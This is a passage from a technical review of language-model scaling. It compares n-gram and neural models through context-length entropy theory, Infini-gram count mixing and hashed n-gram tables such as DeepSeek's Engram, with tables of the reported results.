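| Period | Fall in loss per year, nats per token | Fall in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2026 | 0.022 | 0.03 |
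| After February 2026 | 0.156 | 0.23 |

The second line is 7.1 times steeper, though it covers less than a year.

A simple power law would not produce this bend with steady investment. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used for notable models grows about 4.1-fold a year. With an exponent of 0.093, the excess loss would then fall by about 12% each year, so each year's drop in bits would be smaller than the last. A faster fall requires faster growth in computing power, better methods, more training text, or training text more like the test text.

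The record plots loss against release dates, so it can't separate these causes. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the same chart with computing power on the horizontal axis. Training text could matter too, since a model trained on a larger share of code should predict code better even if nothing else has improved.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a less dramatic explanation. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years. When it solved the problem, two years of research results and unused computing power took effect within a few months. A straight line fitted to the earlier years would then understate the normal rate of progress, and one fitted to 2026 would overstate it. The post does not claim that this is certainly true, but calls it the hypothesis that others have to beat.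 It fits the observation in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

Mowshowitz also reports two concerns about the measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which would affect the loss per token unless the company corrected for it, and there was little held-out code. But he doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact.

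In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper and now at Anthropic, responded with Anthropic's own curve, which also shows loss falling over time. Both curves are evidence that neural models have not yet reached their lowest possible loss, but neither includes an n-gram model, so they do not measure a lead over one.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes an experiment that could separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing power. A company would train a model with this year's methods but last year's computing power, then work out how much computing power last year's methods would need to match it. In Davidson's invented example, a new method reduces the computing power needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a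 factor of 4 at 10²⁵, so measuring it only after scaling up would credit the method with a gain that also required the extra computing power. The company would also have to keep the training text the same to separate the effect of better methods from that of better data.

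## Why more data favours models that read longer contexts

Much of neural models' lead over n-gram models comes from their ability to use longer contexts. An n-gram model soon has too few counts for longer contexts, even in a very large corpus, while a neural model can use more distant words as its training text grows.

### Long contexts rarely repeat

The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, but most of them are nonsense. What matters for an n-gram model is how many of the sequences in new text also occurred in the training text. In *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation*, Chelba, Norouzi and Samy Bengio measured this share for the Penn Treebank:

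| Length of sequence | Share of test sequences that occurred in training |
|---|---|
| 1 word | 100% |
| 2 words | 81% |
| 3 words | 42% |
| 4 words | 18% |
| 5 words | 8.6% |
| 7 words | 3.3% |
| 9 words | 2.0% |

A 9-gram model did no better than a 5-gram on this corpus because it had to rely on shorter sequences for 98% of the test words.

More text raises these shares only slowly. Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Tree?*, counted sequences in 529 million tokens of TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Even in such simple text, 60% of the eight-token sequences occurred only once. Barkeshli and colleagues found only about 130 million of the 2.5 billion possible token pairs in 10 billion tokens of web text, and three-quarters of the pairs they found occurred five times or fewer. Goodman's n-gram models stopped improving at five to seven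 words because longer sequences recur too rarely.

### Entropy as a function of context length

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, studied in 1951 how the entropy of printed English depends on the length of the context. Let Hₙ be the entropy of the next token when the previous n tokens are known:

Hₙ = average of −log₂ P(next token | previous n tokens)

Here P is the true probability in the language, so Hₙ is the lowest cross-entropy that any model limited to n tokens of context can achieve. As n grows, Hₙ falls towards H∞, the entropy of the language.

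The fits of Barkeshli and colleagues imply that web text has an entropy of about 7.8 bits per token when only the previous token is known (leaving out rare pairs). For transformers that read up to 100 tokens of ordinary web text, they estimated a floor of about 4.6 bits. Even with unlimited text, a bigram model would therefore remain about 3.2 bits per token above that floor.

Counting cannot measure Hₙ for long contexts, because the counts are too sparse. Cagnetta and colleagues used neural models instead. A model's average loss after n tokens of context is always at least Hₙ, and gets closer to it as training data grows. For short contexts, the losses of several kinds of network settled on nearly the same curve, which suggests that the curve is a property of the text. It was close to a power law:

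Hₙ − H∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

The exponent γ was 0.325 for TinyStories and 0.265 for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. With an exponent of 0.325, increasing the context from 4 tokens to 32 halves the excess over H∞. In *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues also found that a power law plus a constant fitted the losses of much larger models on web text.

### An LSTM limited to a few words

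A neural model could beat a 5-gram because it uses the same four words better or because it can also use more distant ones. The restricted LSTM of Chelba, Norouzi and Bengio can separate these two explanations. With only eight words of context, it matched an ordinary LSTM on the Penn Treebank. For each prediction, it started with an empty memory, read only those words and then discarded what it had computed. This made training about ten times slower on the larger corpus, but allowed a comparison with an n-gram model given the same context.

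The table shows their results on the Penn Treebank (about a million words) and the One Billion Word Benchmark (0.8 billion words). The network for the larger corpus had two layers. Leads are measured against the Kneser-Ney 5-gram, in bits.

| Model | Perplexity, 1 million words | Lead | Perplexity, 0.8 billion words | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 143 | – | 68 | – |
| LSTM, 4 words of context | 106 | 0.43 | 68 | 0.00 |
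| LSTM, 8 words | 93 | 0.62 | 51 | 0.42 |
| LSTM, 12 words | 90 | 0.67 | 46 | 0.56 |
| LSTM, whole sentence so far | 95 | 0.59 | 43 | 0.66 |

With the same four words of context, the LSTM was 0.43 bits better than the 5-gram on the small corpus and equal to it on the large one. Sharing information between similar words helped when the 5-gram's counts were poor, but had no measurable benefit once the 5-gram was trained on 0.8 billion words. By contrast, the gain from extending the LSTM's context from four words to twelve grew from 0.24 bits on the small corpus to 0.56 on the large one.

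This is the clearest evidence for why the gap between n-gram and neural models can both shrink and grow with data. The lead from better estimates shrinks, as claim (a) predicts, while the lead from longer contexts grows. Baltescu and Blunsom's neural model also used four words of context, and it was only 0.06 bits ahead of Kneser-Ney on 2 billion words. The n-gram model could not have gained as much from a longer context, since going from 5-grams to 8-grams on the benchmark improved it by only about 0.1 bits.

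The sizes of these effects are less certain, because the two corpora differ in vocabulary and the networks differ in design. Chelba, Norouzi and Bengio did not tune the restricted networks for the larger corpus, so a better-tuned network limited to four words of context might still beat Kneser-Ney.

Researchers concluded that an LSTM's memory extends about 9 to 13 words. With one layer, the network limited to 12 words of context nearly matched the one with no limit on the benchmark (a perplexity of 49 against 48). With two layers, a gap of 0.1 bits remained, so the stronger network still benefited from words further back. The estimate therefore applies to those LSTMs on a corpus of shuffled sentences, and transformers later made better use of distant tokens.

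### How much text a longer context needs

Cagnetta and colleagues proposed a theory of why the useful context grows with training data. It starts from how strongly tokens at different distances are related. In a story about a dog, for example, one mention of "dog" makes another more likely twenty words later. For any two tokens a and b, the correlation at distance n is

C(a, b; n) = P(a, with b n places later) − P(a) · P(b)

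This is zero if the two tokens are unrelated. Computing it for every pair of tokens gives a large table, and the table's largest singular value measures the strength of its strongest pattern. The derivation then takes four steps, with D for the number of training tokens:

1. Correlations weaken with distance. Their strength falls roughly as n^(−β), with β = 0.88 for TinyStories and 0.94 for WikiText.
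2. A limited sample contains chance correlations too. Their size is proportional to 1/√D, so a model can detect a real correlation only if n^(−β) is larger than a constant times 1/√D.
3. Solving for n gives the greatest distance at which correlations are detectable, n\* ∝ D^(1/(2β)).
4. If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its loss will be close to the entropy for a context of n\* tokens. The excess loss is then proportional to (n\*)^(−γ).

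Combining the last two steps gives

loss − H∞ ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories the exponent is 0.325 / (2 × 0.88), or about 0.185. Ten times as much text lets the model use tokens 3.7 times as far back, which cuts its excess loss by 35%. For WikiText the exponent is 0.141, and ten times as much text cuts the excess loss by 28%.

On these figures, each doubling of the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much TinyStories text. The requirement grows much faster for a table of counts, because with Cagnetta and colleagues' vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, going from four tokens of context to eight multiplies the number of possible contexts by more than 10¹⁵. They therefore expect n-gram models to fail the assumption in step 4. Such a model might have enough text to detect that two distant tokens are related but still have hardly any counts for the complete contexts that contain them.

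The theory implies that a neural model's lead over an n-gram model of fixed order grows with more data, but by smaller and smaller amounts, until it levels off at the difference between the lowest losses the two models can reach.

### The match with trained models

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the theory by training transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. They tuned the training settings for each amount and checked whether a larger network would do better, so that data would be the main limit. The intervals below are 95% for the measured exponents, while those for the predictions reflect the uncertainty in γ and β.

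| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted exponent | 0.172 to 0.198 | 0.116 to 0.166 |
| Measured, first 5 points of the learning curve | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, first 8 points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Measured, first 12 points | 0.149 to 0.175 | – |

The agreement is impressive given that the formula's two inputs come from statistics of the text and nothing was adjusted to fit the learning curve. On TinyStories, the agreement weakens as the range widens, and with 12 points the intervals barely overlap.

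A second test compared the curves of loss against amount of data for each context length n. According to the theory, these curves should all have the same shape once the loss is multiplied by n^γ and the amount of data is divided by n^(2β). The rescaled curves nearly coincided. For one type of transformer on TinyStories, however, they lined up best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the 0.88 measured from the text.

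The assumption in step 4 also held where Cagnetta and colleagues could check it. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, once there was plenty of text to detect the correlations, the loss approached its limit faster than the overall loss fell. Most of the remaining loss therefore came from the model being unable to use tokens further back.

The tests cover only a small range, since models could use just a few tens of tokens of context even with the largest training sets. Current models train on trillions of tokens and read contexts of 100,000 or more. The value of γ for WikiText is estimated from three points, and the correlations in WikiText follow the fitted power law only up to about 32 tokens.

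The fits also treat H∞ as negligible, which makes the exponents look too small. This affects both γ and the measured learning curve, probably to a similar degree, so the two can still agree. But it makes the formula less reliable for predicting losses close to H∞.

Not every learner has to detect pairs of related tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that convolutional networks can improve faster than the theory allows on some artificial hierarchical data. They don't know whether any network could do the same on ordinary language.

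### The best context length rises with data

If distant tokens become useful only with enough text, a model trained on little text should gain nothing from a very long context. Shi, Ma and colleagues tested this by training small transformers with different context lengths on 200 million to 750 million tokens of web text. Each amount of text had a best context length, beyond which the loss increased. This length grew with the amount of text, as Goodman's plateau for n-gram models had.

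*Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* argues that a longer context lowers the best achievable loss but makes the best prediction harder to learn. This differs slightly from the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, which treats tokens beyond the usable distance as merely useless, although in practice they can make predictions worse.

Even with more text, longer training windows do not always help. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that performance tended to level off or worsen once the window was about 15 to 32 times the average length of the test examples, although this relationship was only approximate. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues also found that fairly small transformers trained on windows of 8 tokens could beat their largest models trained on windows of 1,024 on the first few tokens of a text.

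### N-gram stages during training

Neural models also seem to learn short patterns before long ones within a single training run. Kaplan and colleagues saw this in the losses at different positions in the context. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined the predictions of 1,418 model copies saved at different points in training. The models had 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Most were transformers, but some were Mamba or RWKV models.

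For each copy, they recorded the probabilities of about 78,000 words in sentences that did not occur in the training text, and compared them with n-gram probabilities calculated from the model's own training text with Stupid Backoff. Early in training, a model's predictions correlated most strongly with the frequencies of single words. The correlation with bigrams peaked next, then the correlations with longer n-grams, up to 5-grams, the longest they tested. The earlier correlations fell as the later ones rose, and fell furthest in the largest models.

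This order appeared in all the designs. Early in training, simple statistics (word frequency, 5-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the context) together explained up to 98% of the variation in a model's log-probabilities. Late in training, they still explained at least half, even in the largest models.

The order of the stages fits the idea that usable context grows during training, but their timing is a poor test of how the amount of data affects this growth. Models trained on one corpus generally reached the stages in fewer steps than models trained on another, although the first group's steps each covered about a quarter as many tokens. The number of training steps may therefore matter as well as the amount of text. The evidence is also correlational. A network's predictions can match 5-gram counts even if the network computes nothing like them.

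### Tree-grams

Das and colleagues built a model whose context length and capacity they could vary separately. Their "tree-gram" reads a fixed window of n tokens and turns each into a vector. Each layer then merges neighbouring vectors, roughly halving their number, so a window of 32 tokens needs only five layers. Unlike an n-gram model, the tree-gram is a neural network trained in the usual way and does not store counts.

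The losses of tree-grams trained on TinyStories matched the entropy estimated by the best neural models for each context length up to about eight tokens. With longer contexts, the tree-grams kept improving, up to the longest window of 32 tokens, but fell behind deep transformers.

The other models lacked the depth or sharing to keep improving with longer contexts. One count-based method looked up the longest recent context that also occurred in the training text, and mixed the result with single-word frequencies. Its loss stopped improving at four-token sequences and got worse beyond that. A feedforward network, of the kind Bengio and colleagues introduced, improved up to 16 tokens and got worse at 32. Even transformers needed several layers to benefit from longer contexts. When Das and colleagues gave transformers the same number of parameters and training steps as the tree-grams, shallow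 transformers did worse than the tree-grams at short lengths, while deep ones did better at longer lengths.

A model can therefore read distant tokens without making good use of them. This supports Cagnetta and colleagues' expectation that whether a network learns rapidly within the usable context depends on its type, and that shallow networks may not.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The neural models used to estimate the entropy had about six times as much training as the tree-grams, counting repeated passes over the text. Das and colleagues add that better training methods might close part of the gap. The study is also not fully independent of the theory, since Cagnetta worked on both and both use the same reference models.

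### Power laws without long contexts

A learning curve that follows a power law does not by itself show that a model is using longer and longer contexts. Barkeshli and colleagues obtained such curves from data in which each token depends only on the one before it. They connected about 8,000 points, each representing a token, with about 50,000 random links, and generated sequences by moving from each point to a randomly chosen neighbour. Neither the frequencies of the tokens nor the probabilities of the moves follow a power law.

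The losses of transformers trained on these sequences nevertheless fell as a power law in the amount of data, with an average exponent of 0.75. Detecting more distant correlations cannot explain this, because there is nothing further back to learn. Barkeshli and colleagues don't have a full explanation, but they suggest that larger networks may make it easier for training to find good solutions. That would mainly explain how loss depends on model size.

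They also trained two-layer transformers on artificial text generated from bigram counts and on real web text. The data exponents averaged 0.55 on the bigram text and 0.41 on the web text. This is a surprisingly small difference if longer contexts govern how loss falls on real text. However, these transformers had a context window of only 50 tokens, which may have limited them more than the amount of data did. Their exponents also come from fits that include a floor, unlike those of Cagnetta and colleagues, so the two sets aren't directly comparable.

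Many other mechanisms could produce a power law, so the case for the context theory depends on its more specific predictions, which are the size of the exponent and the common shape of the rescaled curves. Few other mechanisms would match an exponent calculated from two separate measurements of the text.

The random sequences also show how much the neural advantage depends on the kind of data. On these sequences, a table of pair counts would approach the best possible loss with an exponent of 1, compared with 0.75 for the transformers. Counting gains more from additional data than a transformer does when one token of context contains all the useful information.

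## N-gram counts over trillions of tokens, alone and inside neural models

For years after neural networks overtook n-gram models on large corpora, the largest n-gram counts were those used for Stupid Backoff, which covered 2 trillion tokens. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) raised this to 5 trillion and removed the limit on n-gram length. They wanted to know whether counts on this scale were still useful alongside neural models that learn from similar amounts of text. Counts alone can no longer seriously compete with neural models, but they can still improve them. At least two large models from 2026 also include a different kind of n-gram table.

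### Finding the longest match

A table of counts for sequences of every length would be impossibly large, so Infini-gram doesn't build one. It keeps the text itself, together with a suffix array, which lists every position in the text in the alphabetical order of whatever starts there. For the six-letter text "aabaca", the list looks like this:

| Row | Starts at letter | Text from there to the end |
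|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | a |
| 2 | 1 | aabaca |
| 3 | 2 | abaca |
| 4 | 4 | aca |
| 5 | 3 | baca |
| 6 | 5 | ca |

All occurrences of a sequence are in neighbouring rows. For example, rows 1 to 4 begin with "a", so "a" occurs four times. To count a sequence, the program only has to find its first and last rows, which it does by repeatedly halving the list. This takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens.

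Suppose the model has to predict the letter after "cba":

1. It searches for "cba" and finds nothing.
2. It drops the earliest letter, searches for "ba" and finds it in row 5.
3. In the text, only "c" follows "ba", so "c" gets a probability of 1.

A bigram model would have used only the last letter, "a", and rated "a", "b" and "c" as equally likely. In a real corpus of over a trillion tokens, "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern" occurs 42 times, always followed by "Approach".

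In symbols, if s is the longest ending of the context that occurs anywhere in the corpus, then

P(w | context) = c(s w) / c(s)

Stupid Backoff shortens the context whenever the context and the next word have not occurred together, while Infini-gram shortens it only when the context itself has not occurred. Infini-gram's probabilities therefore add up to one without smoothing, but every word that never followed the remaining context gets a probability of zero. A single such word in a test text would make the loss infinite, so Liu, Min and colleagues did not calculate a perplexity for the counts alone.

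The index takes seven bytes per token. For 1.4 trillion tokens, it filled 10 terabytes of disk, while an ordinary table of 5-gram counts would have needed 28 terabytes. One machine built the index in about two days. Looking up a count takes about 20 milliseconds, however long the sequence is.

### The accuracy of counts alone

Liu, Min and colleagues measured how often the counts gave the correct next token a probability above one half, rather than measuring perplexity. The counts came from 360 billion tokens of the Pile, a collection of web pages, books, code and other text, and the test documents were held out from it. The longest-match model passed that threshold for 47% of tokens and a 5-gram model for 29%.

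Accuracy rose with the length of the matched context, exceeding 75% for matches of at least 15 tokens. But matches that long were uncommon, and the median was only six tokens, even though the corpus had over a thousand times as many tokens as Goodman's largest training set had words. For more than half of all tokens, the matched context had only one continuation in the corpus, and that continuation was correct 75% of the time.

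The 47% figure may overstate how well the counts predict text, because many tokens are easy. The counts did well at completing long words such as "hippopotamus", common phrases, and names that had already begun, as in "Trinity College". They did badly at the first token of a name, which depends on who or what the text is about. The words that identify the subject usually fall outside an exact match of six tokens.

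### Mixing counts with neural models

Researchers had combined counts with networks long before this. Mikolov trained a recurrent network jointly with n-gram weights. *Generalizing and Hybridizing Count-Based and Neural Language Models* (Neubig and Dyer, 2016) mixed n-gram probabilities with the predictions of a network that also received information from the counts. *Residual Learning of Neural Text Generation with n-gram Language Model* (Li et al., 2022) added the n-gram model's log-probabilities to the network's scores during training, so that the network could learn to correct the n-gram model's errors. This combination did better than a network alone, but the experiments used only about 100 million tokens and networks of at most 250 million parameters.

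Adding log-probabilities amounts to multiplying probabilities, whereas interpolation averages them:

averaging: P = λ · P_counts + (1 − λ) · P_neural

multiplying: P ∝ P_neural · P_counts^α

Liu, Min and colleagues added the counts to trained neural models by averaging, without retraining the models. They used one weight λ for contexts that had only a single continuation in the corpus and another for the rest. The table gives some of their results on the Pile's test set, with gains in bits per token calculated from the perplexities. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo split text into the same tokens, but Llama-2 splits it differently, so its perplexities are not comparable with theirs.

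| Neural model | Parameters | Tokens counted | Perplexity alone | Perplexity with counts | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.117 billion | 360 billion | 22.9 | 13.6 | 0.75 |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 billion | 360 billion | 14.6 | 9.9 | 0.56 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.125 billion | 360 billion | 14.1 | 10.8 | 0.38 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 360 billion | 7.8 | 6.8 | 0.20 |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 360 billion | 5.8 | 5.1 | 0.20 |
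| Llama-2 | 70 billion | 360 billion | 4.7 | 4.2 | 0.15 |
| Llama-2 | 70 billion | 1.8 trillion | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.24 |

Within each model family, the gain from adding n-gram counts shrank as the neural model grew. The counts helped GPT-Neo less than GPT-2 models of similar size, because GPT-Neo was trained on the Pile itself and GPT-2 on other web text. Each doubling of the counted text increased the gain by roughly the same amount. With counts from 1.8 trillion tokens, the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model had a lower perplexity than the 70-billion-parameter model without them.

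These gains are surprisingly large. In 2016, adding a Kneser-Ney 5-gram to a group of ten LSTMs improved the result by only 0.06 bits per word, and a 2020 study cited by Liu, Min and colleagues found little benefit from mixing n-grams into a transformer. Longer matches and far more text must account for some of the difference. The counts also correctly predicted over 20% of the tokens to which Llama-2 gave a very low probability, so they contain information that the network lacks. But some of the test text may have been in the corpus, and a model that searches for the longest match is well suited to copying it.

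### Test text in the counted corpus

To guard against this, Liu, Min and colleagues removed every training document in which at least 80% of the 13-token sequences also appeared in the test data. This removed 0.6% of the Pile's documents. The filter would keep a long new document that quotes one page of a test document. It is debatable whether such documents should be removed, since people do quote each other in real use.

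The largest gain was on emails from the energy company Enron, which are full of such repetition. Adding counts from the Pile cut a small neural model's perplexity on them from 15.7 to 4.9. Emails often include the messages they reply to, which could explain part of the gain. The neural model had also trained only on text with permissive licences, so it was poorly suited to office email.

A better test uses text written after the corpus was collected. Mixing n-gram counts from 1.8 trillion tokens into the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 improved its predictions by 0.30 bits on the Pile's test set. On new Wikipedia articles from April to August 2023, the same mixture gained only 0 to 0.08 bits, depending on the month. The gain was 0.04 to 0.26 bits when a second model set the mixture weight for each token based on the length and frequency of the match.

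The two tests differ in content as well as date, since the Pile includes program code and other repetitive text in addition to encyclopedia articles. Still, the fall is steep enough to suggest that much of the gain on the Pile came from passages that closely resemble text in the counted corpus. On new prose, a simple mixture with counts from trillions of tokens probably improves a good neural model by less than a tenth of a bit.

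The mixture was not yet suitable for generating text either. In early trials, it sometimes picked a completely irrelevant token based on the n-gram counts, and the neural model then continued from that token and went off topic.

### A table that serves a transformer

The counts in the methods above make their own predictions, but the n-gram tables in some recent transformers only supply information to the network. The network converts the last two or three tokens into a row number, looks up that row of learned numbers and adds them to its internal state, which the remaining layers then process. Like the tree-gram, such a table is learned through ordinary neural training and stores no counts, so its success isn't evidence that a count-based model could compete with a transformer.

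DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published an influential design called Engram in January 2026. As Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe it, the module works in five steps:

1. It merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space, so "Apple" and " apple" count as the same token. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 by 23%.
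2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens as two n-grams. A vocabulary of this size allows about 10¹⁰ pairs and 10¹⁵ triples, too many for each to have its own row. Eight hash functions therefore assign each n-gram to rows in eight smaller tables. Two n-grams may share a row in one table, but they are unlikely to share all eight.
3. It joins the rows it has found into one long vector e.
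4. It compares e with the network's current state h, which already contains information from the wider context, and calculates a gate α between 0 and 1. If the stored information does not fit the context, the gate can stay nearly shut.
5. It multiplies a transformed version of e by α, blends in the results from a few earlier positions and adds the outcome to the state.

Leaving out the blending, steps 4 and 5 are

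α = σ( norm(h) · norm(K e) / √d )

new h = h + α · V e

Here K and V are learned matrices, d is the length of h, norm rescales a vector to a standard size, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

An n-gram lookup inside a neural model is meant to reduce the work the network has to do. Cheng, Tian and colleagues cite an analysis of how a language model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". After the first two layers, the state at the last token represents only the country of Wales. It represents the title by the fourth layer and Diana only by the sixth. A lookup could supply a fixed phrase like this in one step.

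The table gives a transformer storage that takes little compute, but no new context, because the transformer already reads the last three tokens. The added storage should reduce the part of the approximation error that comes from the network's limited size. If that is right, the table's advantage should persist with more training text and shrink as the network gets bigger.

### Engram's gains

Cheng, Tian and colleagues first enlarged the table while keeping the network fixed at 3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. As the table grew from 258,000 to 10 million rows, the loss on held-out text fell along a power law. This result covers only a 39-fold range of table sizes and does not show what happens with a larger network or more text.

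The row numbers depend only on the input tokens, so a computer can fetch the rows from ordinary memory while the graphics processor is still working on earlier layers. Moving a table of 100 billion parameters out of the graphics processor's own memory slowed the model by less than 3%.

A fairer comparison gives both models the same number of parameters. The network in this test already contained expert subnetworks and used only a few of them for each token, so Cheng, Tian and colleagues varied how they divided the inactive parameters between additional experts and the table. Loss was lowest with 20 to 25% in the table, but the gain over experts alone was only 0.014 nats (0.02 bits) per token in a model of about 10 billion parameters. With too much in the table, the model did worse than with experts alone.

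They then trained models of 27 billion parameters on 262 billion tokens. Replacing some experts with a table lowered the loss by only 0.017 bits, but benchmark scores improved more than one would expect from that. Accuracy rose from 57.4% to 60.4% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and from 50.9% to 55.9% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The improvement in reasoning is unexpected for a table of short phrases. The researchers' explanation is that the table frees the early layers for other work. They found that the fifth layer of the model with the table most resembled about the twelfth layer of the model without it.

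A model with a table more than three times as large was still widening its lead in training loss when training ended. That is some evidence that more text does not remove the advantage, at least up to 262 billion tokens.

An outside test was less favourable. *Memory Grafting* (Cheng, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared Engram with additional experts in two smaller models. Averaged over nine benchmarks, Engram was slightly ahead at 2.8 billion parameters (52.4 against 52.0) and slightly behind at 0.92 billion (45.0 against 45.6). At the smaller size, Engram scored nine points lower on one benchmark of yes-or-no questions but averaged half a point higher on the other eight. Differences this small in the overall averages may be chance. The researchers got better results (53.9 at the larger size and up to 47.0 at the smaller) by filling most of the table with the internal states of a larger,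 already trained model instead of training the table from scratch.

### Width, depth and the old question

People once asked whether the advantage of neural models vanishes with scale, and the same question now applies to these tables. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, examined it in *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*, which appeared in the same month as Engram. They compared n-gram tables at the input of a transformer with additional experts, again with equal numbers of parameters, and trained all their test models on 300 billion tokens.

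They found that the table did better relative to experts as networks got wider, meaning a larger internal state, and worse as they got deeper, meaning more layers. In the narrowest network, which used 280 million parameters per token, the table did worse than experts once the whole model had more than 30 times that many. In the widest, which used 1.3 billion per token, the table still had a clear lead when the whole model had 50 times that many. The table's lead shrank sharply in networks with more than 20 layers, each equivalent to two ordinary ones, but it had not disappeared at 40 layers, the most they tried.

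Liu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect of depth to dilution, since every layer adds to the state and shrinks the table's share of it. The findings on Engram suggest another reason. If a table replaces several early layers, a network with many layers needs it less.

They advise adding a table only when a model already has plenty of experts, and giving it no more than half of the parameters. Their own model, LongCat-Flash-Lite, has 68.5 billion parameters, 46% of them in the table. After 1.3 trillion tokens of training, it beat a version with only experts on 9 of 11 benchmarks and had consistently lower training loss. The table's advantage was still present after training on about five times as much text as in the Engram comparison.

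### Lower loss without better answers

The Qwen team at Alibaba tested these tables in August 2026 for a new model with 125 billion parameters plus 51 billion in n-gram tables. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a test that enlarged the table and left the rest of the network unchanged. The benchmark averages below are calculated from the nine scores in that test, and table size is relative to the vocabulary of 250,000 tokens.

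| Table size | Loss | Average of nine benchmarks | Mathematics (MATH) | Chinese exams (C-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No table | 1.585 | 50.2 | 32.5 | 66.9 |
| 20 times the vocabulary | 1.553 | 53.3 | 37.4 | 71.8 |
| 50 times | 1.541 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 72.1 |
| 100 times | 1.534 | 53.5 | 37.0 | 73.8 |
| 200 times | 1.526 | 53.3 | 35.3 | 74.9 |

Loss fell steadily, as it had in the Engram tests, but the benchmark average stopped improving almost immediately, and only the scores on the Chinese exams kept rising. A bigger table may mostly help the model predict rarer names and phrases, which lowers the average loss a little but seldom determines whether it answers a maths problem correctly. Goodman similarly complained that a real improvement in prediction, as measured by perplexity, may matter little in practice.

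When the Qwen team removed experts to make room for the table, the best split again gave the table a quarter of the parameters. This lowered the loss by only 0.005, compared with 0.014 for Engram, and brought no clear improvement on benchmarks. The Qwen models trained on about three times as many tokens per active parameter as the Engram models, which might have reduced the table's advantage, but the networks and test texts also differed too much to be sure.

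Some details of the two studies also conflict. Merging similar tokens helped Engram but made no consistent difference for Qwen. Engram worked best in the second layer, while the Qwen team found that almost any layer worked. They chose the second layer so that the computer could fetch the rows while it computed the first.

### How much network a table replaces

Most of these studies used the same training settings for models with and without a table, a practice that has proved badly misleading at times on small corpora. *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?* (Kocur, 2026), a November study by an independent researcher, tuned the two kinds of model separately. It tested Chorus, a module by Stephen Chung and Wenyu Du that adds hashed tables of token pairs and triples to the input and to many of the later layers.

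Kocur trained networks of five sizes on 1.34 billion tokens of Polish printed before 1918, with and without a table about as large as the network. The comparison estimates how large a network without the table would have to be to match the loss of one with it. Gains are converted to bits per token.

| Parameters in the network | Gain, same learning rate | Gain, each at its best rate | Plain network with the same loss |
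|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.34 times as large |
| 47 million | 0.11 | 0.07 | 1.29 times |
| 107 million | 0.09 | 0.04 | 1.20 times |
| 204 million | 0.06 | 0.03 | 1.18 times |
| 349 million | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.16 times |

Tuning the learning rate separately removed between a third and a half of the table's apparent gain, because the shared rate had been too low and held back the plain networks more than those with the table. The remaining gain shrank as the network grew, both in bits and as a multiple of the network's size.

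More training text made much less difference. At 16 million and 47 million parameters, Kocur trained on half, the full and twice the normal amount, and the gain stayed within 0.005 bits of the same value. In the larger networks, the gain fell slightly from half to the full amount, but by no more than repeated runs of the same model can differ. This fits the idea that a table makes up for a network's lack of storage, since a bigger network adds storage and more text does not.

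The decline with network size may not contradict the Meituan team's result for wider networks. Kocur's networks became deeper as well as wider, going from 8 layers to 24, and the added depth may have outweighed the added width. Also, the Meituan team compared a table with additional experts, whereas Kocur compared one with a larger plain network.

Each parameter in the table replaced at most about a third of a network parameter, and parameters in very large tables replaced far less. A network of 47 million parameters with a table of about a billion still had a higher loss than a plain network of 107 million. The table's advantage is speed, because a lookup takes little computation. With equal-sized tables, the models trained 3 to 11% faster than plain networks with the same loss.

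These models are small, were trained on an unusual corpus, and have a vocabulary of only 8,000 tokens. When Kocur used larger vocabularies, the gain at 47 million parameters fell by almost half, from 0.033 bits per byte of text with 8,000 tokens to 0.018 with 64,000, partly because the larger vocabulary left room for fewer n-grams in the table. Large models have vocabularies of 128,000 tokens or more, and many of those tokens are already whole words or common combinations, so a table of pairs and triples may help them less. But large models also have room for much larger tables.

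### Putting the counts back

In *The Count* (October 2026), Magnusson, Smith and Koh put real n-gram counts inside a transformer. They counted sequences of up to six tokens in a corpus of about 6 trillion tokens. Their method, COUNT, keeps a list of the most frequent next tokens for every context that is common enough, with scores from Stupid Backoff.

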